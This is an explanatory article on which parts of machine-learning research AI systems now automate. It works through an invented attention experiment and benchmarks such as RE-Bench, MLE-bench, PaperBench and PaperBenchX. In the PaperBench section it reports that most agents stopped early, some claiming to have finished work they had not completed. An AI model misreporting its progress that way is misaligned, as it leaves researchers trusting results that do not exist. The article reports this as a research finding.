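# Machine-learning research as a mix of coding, reading, mathematics and judgment

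## What machine-learning researchers do, task by task

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Machine-learning researchers look for better ways to build and train these programs, and study how they behave. They read papers, write and debug code, start and monitor long computing jobs, calculate averages and margins of error, and decide what a result means and what to try next. AI systems now help with much of this work, though far more with some parts than others. Most of the help comes from general-purpose language models, not from tools made for one research task.

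A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, a computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers begin with pretraining, the broadest stage of training, which adjusts the weights until the model predicts large amounts of text and code well. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses, either with worked examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely.

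A general-purpose model is one trained on text and code from many subjects that people can use for many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, such a model only produces text, so for research work developers run it in a loop with tools. The model writes code, a computer runs the code, and the output goes back to the model as new text. A model run this way is called an agent, and the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold. Researchers compare models or agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a simple procedure for scoring the answers.

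People call an AI system narrow for three different reasons, which are often confused. Its training data may come from a single field, as with a model trained only on protein sequences. Its outputs may take only one form, as with a program that only picks the settings for a training run. Or it may have a single goal, such as making one piece of software run faster. A system can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. For example, a general-purpose model has very broad training data, but it has a very narrow goal if its scaffold uses it only to produce faster versions of one program.

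### A small project from start to finish

The following project and its numbers are invented for illustration. A researcher wants to know whether a form of attention that needs less computation harms a small language model. Attention is the part of the network that relates words to each other. The standard form computes a score for each token against itself and every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n + 1)/2 scores, or about 8.4 million when n is 4,096, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. The alternative scores each token against only the most recent 256 tokens, itself included. For the same 4,096 tokens, that takes about 1 million scores, about an eighth as many.

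She starts with the literature, since somebody may have answered the question already. Several groups have tried windows, and one of their papers makes a point she had missed. Because a network stacks its attention layers, a token can pick up information from a token 255 places back, which has already picked up information from 255 places before that. With twelve layers, information can travel about 3,000 tokens. This reading and a little arithmetic change her question. Within that range, information from distant words can still reach a token, but it has to travel in several steps, and any harm ought to show up in text where distant words matter.

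So she has to decide what would count as harm. One measure is the loss on unseen text, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. She adds a recall test, in which the model reads a fact early in a passage and has to give it later. Both versions of the model will have the same size, data and number of training steps, so that only the attention differs. She will train each version five times from different random starting points, because runs of the same design rarely end at exactly the same loss. She needs judgment to choose measures that reflect what a user of the model would care about, and statistics to choose the number of runs, which also depends on how much computing time she has.

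Next she writes the code. The change is a short mask that blocks every score outside the window, and she adds it to a colleague's training program, which she first has to read. In the trial run, the loss drops far below that of the ordinary model, and no error message appears. She uses her judgment and suspects a bug, because restricting what a model can see should not make it so much better. After an hour of reading the code, she finds that her mask opens the window in both directions, so the model can see the token it is supposed to predict. She fixes this with one line. The corrected version saves no time, because the program still computes all 8.4 million scores and throws most of them away. To save time, she needs a routine that skips the blocked scores on the graphics processor, which calls for a rarer kind of programming skill.

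The ten runs take four days. One stops overnight when a machine fails, and she restarts it from its last saved state. In another, the loss jumps and then recovers, and she has to decide whether to intervene.

The ordinary model ends with an average loss of 3.21 and the windowed one with 3.23. Runs of the same design have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the standard error of the difference between two averages of five runs is 0.01 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.006. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is small. The difference is much larger on the recall test. When the fact lies 2,000 tokens back, the ordinary model answers correctly 85% of the time and the windowed model 30%. Most words in ordinary text are easy to predict from the words just before them, so this failure barely raises the average loss, even though it would ruin the model for long documents.

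She could now write up what she has, restore full attention in every fourth layer and run the comparison again, or drop the subject for a better one. She can't settle this by calculation. Each distinct piece of the project, from the literature search to this last choice, is a component task. Research judgment, or research taste, is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, interpret results and decide what to do next.

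### What eight researchers reported in 2024

Real projects have much the same parts. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one was at a start-up. They described a loop of creating a hypothesis, designing an experiment (which for Owen includes writing and debugging the code), running it and analysing the result. Seven also mentioned studying other people's work, and six mentioned the importance of communication, mostly informal talk within a project. Researchers also go through smaller versions of the loop while coding, when they find a bug or an odd number, guess at a cause and devise a test for it, as happened with the mask that opened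 both ways.

The time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance. Six of the eight participants stressed how much depends on planning and the choice of hypothesis, since a dull or unimportant topic weakens the rest of the project. Their descriptions suggest that these tasks get little separate time. Owen could not estimate how much, because thinking about hypotheses overlaps with reading and designing experiments. Engineering and debugging also mattered to all eight, and took far longer. One participant estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work.

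The mix also varies widely between researchers. Owen asked what would change if an agent could replace a model's attention with a sparse form (one that computes only some of the scores, like the window above), then retrain the model and test it. One participant had spent at least a month on such variants and thought the agent would automate 60% of the work. Another estimated it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task, while two participants with large experiments described running them as a serious burden, and one of the two kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs.

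All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, meaning coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. Owen summarised their views in a chart that places writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs among the easier tasks to automate, and high-level planning and the analysis of results among the harder ones. Detailed planning of experiments, making code efficient and organising large training jobs fall in between, partly because the participants disagreed about how formulaic such work is.

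They disagreed much more about how far automation would go. Two expected agents that would implement and run experiments from a description in plain language, four expected better assistants but few fully automated tasks, and two expected only a modest effect. One of the doubters called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound for an assistant. Reliability was one of the main worries. If an agent tests a new design and reports failure, the researcher cannot tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake, and checking may use up the time saved. Another participant thought writing the code oneself is part of the research, because it forces the researcher to notice every decision that might later explain a strange result. The same person pointed out that bugs that produce wrong numbers without an error message are much harder to find than the explicit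 error in Owen's test case.

The eight participants, some of whom Owen found through professional connections, estimated their own time from memory when GPT-4 was still a natural point of comparison. Their description of the work has held up better than their forecasts. Two years into the five-year forecast period, the cautious forecasts already look too low. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

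### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Owen's chart has eight broad kinds of task. In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a much finer division in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. O*NET is the database in which the US Department of Labor describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks and skills. Economists use it to estimate how AI may affect jobs. The first task in its nearest entry to an AI researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. Nearly everything in the attention project would fit that description, so the entry can't be used to identify which parts of the project an AI system could do.

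The list of tasks was meant to help with forecasting. People who predict when AI will automate AI research tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. When one of these measures rises, the list lets them ask which parts of a researcher's job the improvement covers and which it doesn't.

The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate (Envisioning's glossary entry *O*NET for AI R&D*, 2026). Each phase turns an input into an output. "Run", for instance, may start from a benchmark with its scaffolds and infrastructure and end with a set of final results. This phase has three subdivisions: monitoring runs in progress and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines healthy and busy, and keeping a finished model available to its users. Across all six phases, the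 subdivisions contain over sixty tasks.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. By that rule, "debugging" in the attention project should probably be two tasks, one for errors that stop the program and one for errors that let it run but produce wrong numbers. They divided tasks even more finely where the work depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. They also considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development (pretraining, post-training and use) but decided against it, partly because tasks like writing code for experiments would have appeared under every stage.

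Each task carries a rating from 0 to 5, its automation level. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the invented project.

| Level | What AI does | In the attention project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of use | The researcher writes and tests everything herself |
| 1 | Marginal help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | She asks a model what a library function does |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while the human mostly drives and reviews everything | A model completes lines of the mask as she types |
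| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while the human makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent writes the mask and then the recall test, each to her detailed instructions |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while the human supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a comparison of the two forms of attention, corrects the agent once and approves the result |
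| 5 | Works alone from end to end, with little or no human involvement | An agent makes the comparison and nobody steps in |

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has since rated its own research work on this scale, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported.

The ratings in the list itself are the authors' own estimates, which they call quite subjective. They compiled the tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, without timing anybody at work. They had frontier AI companies in mind, so the list will fit a graduate student's week less well. They ask readers to report any missing or wrongly described tasks. Epoch AI publishes posts of this kind as the views of their authors, not the organisation.

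Two of their caveats are more fundamental. AI systems may come to make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. Some tasks may also disappear. For example, agents with other ways of communicating might never need a memo that summarises the main findings. One can add that counting tasks ignores that some take up more of a project than others. Also, a high level on fifty of the sixty tasks would speed up a project very little if everything had to wait for the other ten.

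### Four skills in six phases

The six phases group a project's work by purpose, while coding, reading, mathematics and judgment group it by the abilities a person or machine needs. One phase can require several abilities, some of which other phases also require. Here is the attention project again, sorted both ways.

| Phase | Coding | Reading | Mathematics | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | A quick trial of the idea | Earlier papers on windows | The number of scores saved | Whether the question is worth two weeks |
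| Design | – | How other groups tested recall | How many runs it takes to detect a small gap | What counts as harm |
| Build | The mask and the fast routine | The colleague's training program | Which scores the window keeps | Distrust of a loss that is too good |
| Run | A script that restarts dead runs | Logs | – | Whether to leave a jump in the loss alone |
| Analyse | Plots | Wrong answers in the recall test | The standard error | Why the two measures point in different directions |
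| Communicate | A version that others can run | Comments from colleagues | Error bars in the figures | How strong a claim to make |

A tool that only wrote code would help with the tasks in five of these rows but finish none of them. The same is true of a tool that only searched papers or only did statistics. Even "build", which looks like pure programming, went wrong in the example at a point where the researcher needed to doubt a number.

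There are several possible explanations for why general-purpose models have helped machine-learning researchers more than narrow tools have. One is coverage, the share of a project's tasks on which a tool gives useful help. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an economic model, treats the share of tasks that AI performs as one of three main determinants of its effect on a field, along with its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks (the tasks that limit overall progress). Another is transfer, since training on one kind of task may improve a model's work on another. Practice in mathematics, for example, may make it better at finding bugs. A single system that stays with a project from the initial reading to the final plots may also avoid hand-offs, where work passes from one person or program to another and some of the context gets lost. It's also possible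 that breadth matters little, and that general-purpose models are ahead because companies have put far more computing power and money into them than anyone has put into narrow tools.

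## Coding and running experiments: what RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench test

Owen's participants expected AI to take over coding and debugging first. These are also the easiest parts of research to test, because a computer can run a program and measure the result. A whole project is much harder to test because it may take months, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and experts may disagree about whether the result was worth having. Benchmark designers get around this by making some of the researcher's decisions themselves. They fix the question, supply the data or choose the measure of success, so the agent's score can only reflect the decisions left to it.

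### RE-Bench: seven problems in research engineering

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, published RE-Bench in 2024. The benchmark has seven environments, each with one open-ended problem for a human expert or an agent to work on. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) point out in *PaperBench* that most of the environments have a scoring function that measures a solver's progress exactly. The solver can try something, look at the score and try again.

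Two of the environments are about speed. In one, the solver has to speed up a script that finetunes a language model, or trains an existing model further on new examples. METR times the improved script on 1,000 examples. The original takes 272 seconds and the official solution takes 94. To reach that speed, a solver has to read somebody else's code, measure which parts are slow and know enough about the hardware to remove the waste.

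The other speed problem involves a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor. The kernel computes a prefix sum, or running total, which turns the list 3, 1, 4 into 3, 4, 8. Each total depends on all the numbers before it, but a graphics processor is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once. A standard trick is to cut the list into blocks, work out the running totals inside each block, and then add the sum of all earlier blocks. The starting kernel takes 4.76 milliseconds and the official solution takes 1.6. Writing the fast routine in the attention project requires the same skill.

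In another environment, the solver must predict the best hyperparameters for a model, which are the settings a researcher chooses before training. The solver has to use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size and the length of its training. The code is easy to write, and the work is mainly choosing informative experiments and fitting a curve to the results. The remaining environments require debugging, designing a model under constraints, and prompting, which means finding instructions that make another model do a task well. This sorting by skill is an interpretation and does not affect the scoring.

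For both speed problems, the score is the natural logarithm of the running time, so lower is better. The finetuning script starts at ln 272, or about 5.6, and the official solution reaches ln 94, or about 4.5. Equal proportional cuts in running time improve the score equally. Cutting the time from 272 seconds to 136 improves the score by ln 2, about 0.69, and so does cutting it from 136 to 68, even though the second cut saves half as many seconds.

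Raw scores from different problems have different units, so an average of them would mean nothing. The usual remedy is to rescale each problem so that the starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution gets 1. For the finetuning script, a solver who reaches *t* seconds would then get

(ln 272 − ln *t*) / (ln 272 − ln 94).

A time of 160 seconds gives a score of 0.5. A time of 32 seconds gives about 2, because scores can exceed the reference solution's.

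According to Starace and colleagues, agents were ahead of human experts on RE-Bench at first but fell behind when the attempts went on for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar result on a benchmark of research engineering, where agents did better than humans at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones.

That result no longer describes the strongest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* dataset converts METR's published logs into passes and failures. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a success rate of 45%, Claude Opus 4.5 has 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has 97%. RE-Bench is therefore no longer hard enough to separate the best models. A pass also doesn't show how good the solution was, so we can't tell from these rates whether an agent would now beat the best experts over eight hours or more.

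### Anthropic's test of training code

Anthropic runs a test much like RE-Bench's speed problems every time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

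This is a large gain for eleven months and is in line with the RE-Bench results. But the number 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and code that experts had already tuned would leave less to gain. METR's official solutions to its two speed problems are each about 3 times as fast as the starting code. The human figure is the time needed for a fourfold speed-up, so it doesn't measure how far a person could get in a week. Anthropic also designed the test and ran it on its own models.

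Even taken at face value, the result covers only a small part of a research project. In the attention project, a faster program would have shortened the four days of training. But an agent that only had to speed up the program and preserve its behaviour would have kept the faulty mask, unless one of the checks tested for it.

### MLE-bench: 75 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Organisers publish a problem, a dataset and a formula for scoring predictions, and contestants compete for places on a leaderboard. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *MLE-bench* for OpenAI from 75 past competitions. They started with 5,673 and removed any that Kaggle vets less strictly, that have little relevance to modern work, or whose grading they could not reproduce. The remaining problems include predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade and finding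 ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

An agent receives the description and the data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It must train a model to make the predictions, because the rules forbid writing them from its own knowledge. A tool checks whether its file of predictions is valid but does not reveal the score. Chan and colleagues then compare the final score with those of the people who entered the original competition.

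Each competition scores predictions in its own way, so MLE-bench uses Kaggle's medals as a common scale. Bronze goes to the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 teams or more, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 40% in smaller ones. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. An agent that won a medal in all 75 competitions would be among the most successful contestants in Kaggle's history, since only nine people had ever won medals in that many.

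The comparison with humans isn't exact. Contestants often had weeks, while the agents had a day. But some of the competitions are old, so agents could use methods that didn't exist when the contestants took part.

The best agent in 2024 used o1-preview, an OpenAI model, and won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. To estimate figures like this, Chan and colleagues make *n* attempts, count the *c* that win a medal, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains at least one of these:

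pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. They then average over all competitions. If 3 of 16 attempts win a medal, the chance is 19% with one attempt and 90% with eight.

If the agent had the same 16.9% chance in every competition, it would win a medal in 1 − 0.831⁸, or about 77%, of them within eight attempts. Its medal rate only doubled, from 16.9% to 34.1%, so it must have had almost no chance in many of the competitions, however often it tried. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can pick out the good one. Kaggle's grading program does this, but a researcher with eight conflicting answers to a new question has no such program.

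Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where a well-known approach was enough, but struggled to debug their code and recover from mistakes. Some started programs that used up the machine's memory, which ended the run. The agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take. In a trial with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a second graphics processor made no clear difference, and the logs the researchers inspected contained no attempt to use it.

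The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. AIDE writes many candidate programs, keeps those that score well on held-back data and prompts the model to improve them. It continues until it runs out of time or reaches the allowed number of programs, whereas the other two scaffolds often let the model stop early, sometimes within minutes. A broader scaffold was therefore no advantage here, although all three scaffolds relied on a model with very broad training.

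Some of these agents' weaknesses still appear in recent work. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, ran AIDE with GPT-5-mini, a small model, on nine competitions with tabular data. AIDE builds a tree of programs by trying to improve or repair earlier ones. When a program crashes, AIDE uses the error message only in the attempt to repair that program, so other branches run into the same error, often dozens of times in one run. Repeats made up 46% of the bugs the agent encountered.

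Au and colleagues added a shared list of known errors and working fixes to the instructions for every new program. Repeats fell to 7.8%, and gold medals rose from 22 to 38 in 90 runs, with no change to the model. The missing error messages are a kind of failed hand-off, which can also happen in a single system if its scaffold loses the context.

They also found that the agents analysed the data before building a model, much as a human would, but then took little notice of their findings. When Au and colleagues inserted misleading findings into the agents' context, the agents tended to ignore those too. An agent can therefore analyse data without using the results in its decisions, and a leaderboard score would not reveal this.

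Medal rates have risen a great deal since 2024, but the newer reports are hard to compare with the original. *The FM Agent* (2025) covers all 75 competitions and claims the best result on the leaderboard in 33 of them. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions (86%), with one attempt at each. One more failure would have lowered the rate to 71%. All seven come from the 22 easiest competitions, where an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours. The 86% shows that a current agent can win medals in competitions of this kind, but it isn't directly comparable to the 16.9%.

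Better scores would also leave the main limitation in place. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a Kaggle competition comes with a clear problem, clean and well-documented data, and a fixed measure of success, whereas AI researchers often have to work these out themselves. If the attention project had been a competition for the lowest average loss, the windowed model would have done almost as well as the ordinary one, and nobody would have noticed its poor recall, because competitors don't have to decide what to test.

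### PaperBench: writing the code, running it and getting the result

Replicating a published paper requires more of these decisions. The easier version is to rerun existing code. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code and data, and has to run the code and confirm that it gets the paper's results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark (scored close to 100%) fifteen months later.

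PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues built at OpenAI, gives the agent a paper but no code. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, all from the small share that the conference selected for special attention. The agent also receives some clarifications from the paper's authors. It may search the web but not look at the authors' code, so it has to write every program itself. At the end, a fresh machine runs the agent's work from a single script, so the agent can't get credit for results it typed in by hand.

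Since a replication is rarely all right or all wrong, the 20 papers have rubrics with 8,316 separate requirements, which Starace and colleagues wrote together with one author of each paper. The requirements are of three types:

- **Code development:** the source code appears to contain a correct version of some part of the method.
- **Execution:** a particular experiment actually ran when the machine started the script.
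- **Result match:** the output supports a particular finding of the paper.

Each requirement counts as 1 or 0, and the total is a weighted average. A rubric for the attention project might give a weight of 1 to a correct mask, 1 to completing the ten training runs and 2 to reproducing the gap on the recall test. A replication that met only the first two requirements would score (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%.

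Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main experiment, with an average of 21.0%. The separate scores for the three types of requirement are more informative than this average. "Step by step" in the table means that the scaffold prompted the model for only the next step each time and prevented it from finishing early.

| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
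| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, step by step | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, step by step, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents wrote a good deal of plausible code but reproduced almost none of the results. Anyone's scores would drop somewhat, because an experiment can't run until all the code it needs is there, and a result can't match until the experiment has run. The humans' scores also fall steeply, but their execution score is still 28% of their score for code, compared with 5% for Claude. Twelve hours were available, but the scripts that the agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes, presumably much less than the original experiments.

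The scores for code are also the least certain. Grading one replication by hand takes tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues had a language model do it. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers it found. A perfect grader gets 1, and random guessing gets a little under 0.5. The model scored 0.94 on matching results but only 0.72 on code development, where it had to decide whether code was correct without seeing what the code did. This is difficult because wrong code can look right, as the mask that opened in both directions did until the researcher saw the loss.

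For the human attempts, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were working towards, a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and the one who had made the most progress on each paper after a week continued. Participants could use AI assistants, so the comparison is between an agent alone and a person with AI help. Their recorded hours include time when experiments ran unattended.

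OpenAI's o1 was ahead of the humans for the first hours, but it made most of its progress in the first hour and its score barely rose after that. The humans had overtaken it by the 24-hour mark. On the three papers with the longest human attempts, the best humans reached 41.4% after 48 hours and o1 reached 26.6%. Starace and colleagues think the humans may have started slowly because they were working out what the paper meant, while the model could write a lot of code right away but could not plan how to improve it. Most models stopped early when the scaffold allowed it, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem they couldn't solve.

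These numbers are from early 2025, and models have since become much better at working for hours without help. The numbers are still useful for separating parts of the work that people tend to group together as "coding", because a model could write most of the right functions and still be far from a working experiment.

### Replication in other sciences

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) shows where current agents have difficulty, though mostly outside machine learning. It contains 93 replication tasks from 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. Each task is built around one claim from a published paper. The agent receives the paper, a specification of what to reproduce and the field's scientific software, and has between 4 and 72 hours. As in PaperBench, a fresh run has to regenerate all the evidence.

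The scoring again has three parts. Modelling covers the assumptions, inputs and settings. Execution covers running the software properly, and validation covers whether the output supports the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did best overall, with 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation. The ten agents averaged 63%, 62% and 43%.

On PaperBench, agents' scores dropped steeply between writing the code and running it. The steep drop comes later on PaperBenchX, where agents run the software almost as well as they set up the model but then lose points on whether the results hold up. The scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and agents on PaperBenchX start with working software and the outline of a submission. That help probably accounts for some of the improvement in execution.

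One of the photonics tasks shows a failure at the last stage. The paper describes a device that passes light into a chip and should work for both polarisations, the two directions in which the light wave can vibrate. GPT-6 Astra ran all the simulations and got full marks for execution, but 42% for validation. In one of its results, less than 5% of the light in one polarisation got through. An experienced researcher would probably have stopped at this number and looked for a mistake, since it contradicts the purpose of the device.

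Partial successes like this rarely add up to a complete replication. Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced if its total score is above 90%. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, although its average score was 59%. For 71 of the tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, it fully reproduced the task only 17% of the time. There was almost no relation between the number of steps an agent took and its score.

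Scores differ widely between fields, averaging 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters. The materials tasks include calculating the surface energy of aluminium and the electronic bands of molybdenum disulphide, both of which have well-established methods. To reproduce a filter, an agent has to build its geometry in commercial simulation software, where small errors can change the result completely. This may explain much of the gap, but there are only four materials tasks and five filter tasks, so a few unusual papers could also have produced it. The best model also varied by field, with GPT-6 Astra leading in six and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 leading in three each.

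The grading has one weakness, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, judged the requirements that needed scientific interpretation and was also one of the ten models under test. Fixed checks of units, file formats and numerical tolerances limit the possible effect, but they cannot replace an independent judge.

These results suggest that agents may do worse at machine-learning research when the tools are unfamiliar. Most experiments in the field use a few popular software libraries, which appear in a great many public programs that models have trained on. An agent that works well with these libraries may not work as well with a laboratory's private tools or a new kind of chip.

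### What the benchmarks leave out

Together, the benchmarks support the claim that the best agents now code as well as skilled humans or better, and much faster, when the goal is fixed and a program can score each attempt. They test debugging only in part, since a bug that produces wrong numbers without an error message may not show up in any score. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

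The table below sorts the benchmarks' contents by the six phases of Epoch AI's list of research tasks.

| Phase | What the benchmarks include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | – | Choosing a question, or dropping a weak one |
| Design | Choosing a model and its settings; planning runs for a scaling law | Deciding what to measure and which comparison is fair |
| Build | Writing, repairing and speeding up programs | Changing a large body of code while colleagues are working on it |
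| Run | Experiments on one machine, for hours or a few days | Training runs spread over many machines |
| Analyse | Checking results against a score or a published finding | Explaining a result that nobody expected |
| Communicate | Handing over code that others can run | Writing the paper, and discussing half-finished ideas |

Some of these gaps come from how the designers chose their tasks. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues excluded papers that needed several machines working together, data from human participants or access to a company's private models. They also left out purely theoretical papers and any that did not explain the method in enough detail. These exclusions are a reasonable way to keep the test fair and affordable, but they also favour agents, because the features that make a task hard to score often make it hard to do.

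PaperBench also put agents at a disadvantage by giving them no help, so one misunderstanding at the start could spoil a whole attempt. At work, a researcher could correct it with a single message and let the agent continue. An agent that would fail most of these replications alone can therefore still give a laboratory a lot of useful help.

Feedback is also much slower in real research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers face ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Anthropic's speed test returns a result within minutes, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts a day on a problem like that, but perhaps only one a week if each attempt means training a large model. Choosing what to try first then matters much more, and a benchmark with quick scoring hardly measures this skill.

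Finally, every paper in PaperBench had already found an effect, and reviewers had judged each paper to be among the best at the conference. An agent that fails to reproduce the effect has probably made a mistake, so it can keep looking for the bug. The researcher in the attention project did not know whether there was an effect to find. If her two models had performed the same, she would have had to decide whether the window was harmless, the test was too easy or the code was wrong.

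## Reading papers, code and logs

The coding benchmarks begin after much of the reading is done. In the attention project, the researcher had to read before she knew what to test. She searched for earlier work to find out whether the idea was new, and took methods and numbers from the papers she found to use as baselines (existing results to compare her own with). She read her colleague's program to see where the mask belonged, and read it again to find the bug. She read the logs and plots from her own runs to interpret the experiment. An AI system can do well at one of these kinds of reading and badly at another.

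### How a literature system answers a question

A language model without search tools answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and comes without reliable references. A literature system adds a search of real papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe one that covers 45 million open-access papers. They cut the papers into passages of 250 words, about 234 million in all. A small neural network, the retriever, then turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. When somebody asks a question, the system goes through these steps:

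1. The retriever turns the question into a vector and picks the 100 passages with the closest vectors. The system adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and from a web search.
2. Another network, the reranker, reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores its relevance. This is more accurate than comparing vectors, but the reranker has to run again for every passage, which would take far too long for all 234 million.
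3. A language model receives the best passages, usually ten if the question needs several papers. It drafts an answer with references to the passages.
4. The model writes up to three comments on its draft and revises it. If a comment points out a gap, the system searches again.
5. The model checks whether the claims that need support have it, and adds missing citations.

More recent systems often leave the search to an agent, which chooses each query after seeing the previous results. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) first gives agents a paper's header and a preview, so that they open full sections only when needed. This saves time, although an agent could miss a paper whose abstract doesn't mention the relevant point.

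Asai and colleagues tested their system on 100 computer-science questions, for which experts had listed what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 45.0 out of 100 from memory, 52.4 when it also received retrieved passages, and 57.7 with the whole process. More than half of the gain came from adding the retrieved passages. PaperQA2, an earlier literature system that also used GPT-4o, scored 45.6, but Asai and colleagues had to rebuild its collection of papers and could not include those behind paywalls.

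They also asked 16 scientists to compare the system's answers with 108 expert answers, each of which had taken almost an hour to write. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a small model that Asai and colleagues had trained. OpenScholar probably benefited from giving longer answers. They averaged 706 words with GPT-4o and 1,447 with the small model, compared with 424 for the experts', according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

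A reader may also prefer an answer that reaches the wrong conclusion. SciConBench, a benchmark from Princeton, compares agents' answers with experts' written conclusions on about 9,100 questions. The best agent in the original tests scored only 0.337 out of 1 on F1 for factual content.

### Missed papers

A search can return many relevant papers and still miss important ones. In one case from *ScholarQuest* (2026), agents had to find the 11 papers that use deep reinforcement learning to summarise videos. An agent called PaperScout found nine with its first four searches and the last two by following citations from papers it already had. Two other agents stopped at eight and seven, and a reader would have seen no sign in their results that any papers were missing.

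In that case, the agents had a specific target. In *Inspire*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the harder search at the start of a project. They rewrote each of 476 computer-science papers as a description of its problem, without the solution. An agent could search only work that had appeared at least three months before the original paper, and it had to submit a ranked list of up to ten papers. The researchers compared this list with the earlier work that the original paper had cited and built on.

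The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 21.5% of this earlier work on average. It found at least one of the papers for 72.3% of the problems. Among problems with three or more such papers, it found at least three for only 32.1%.

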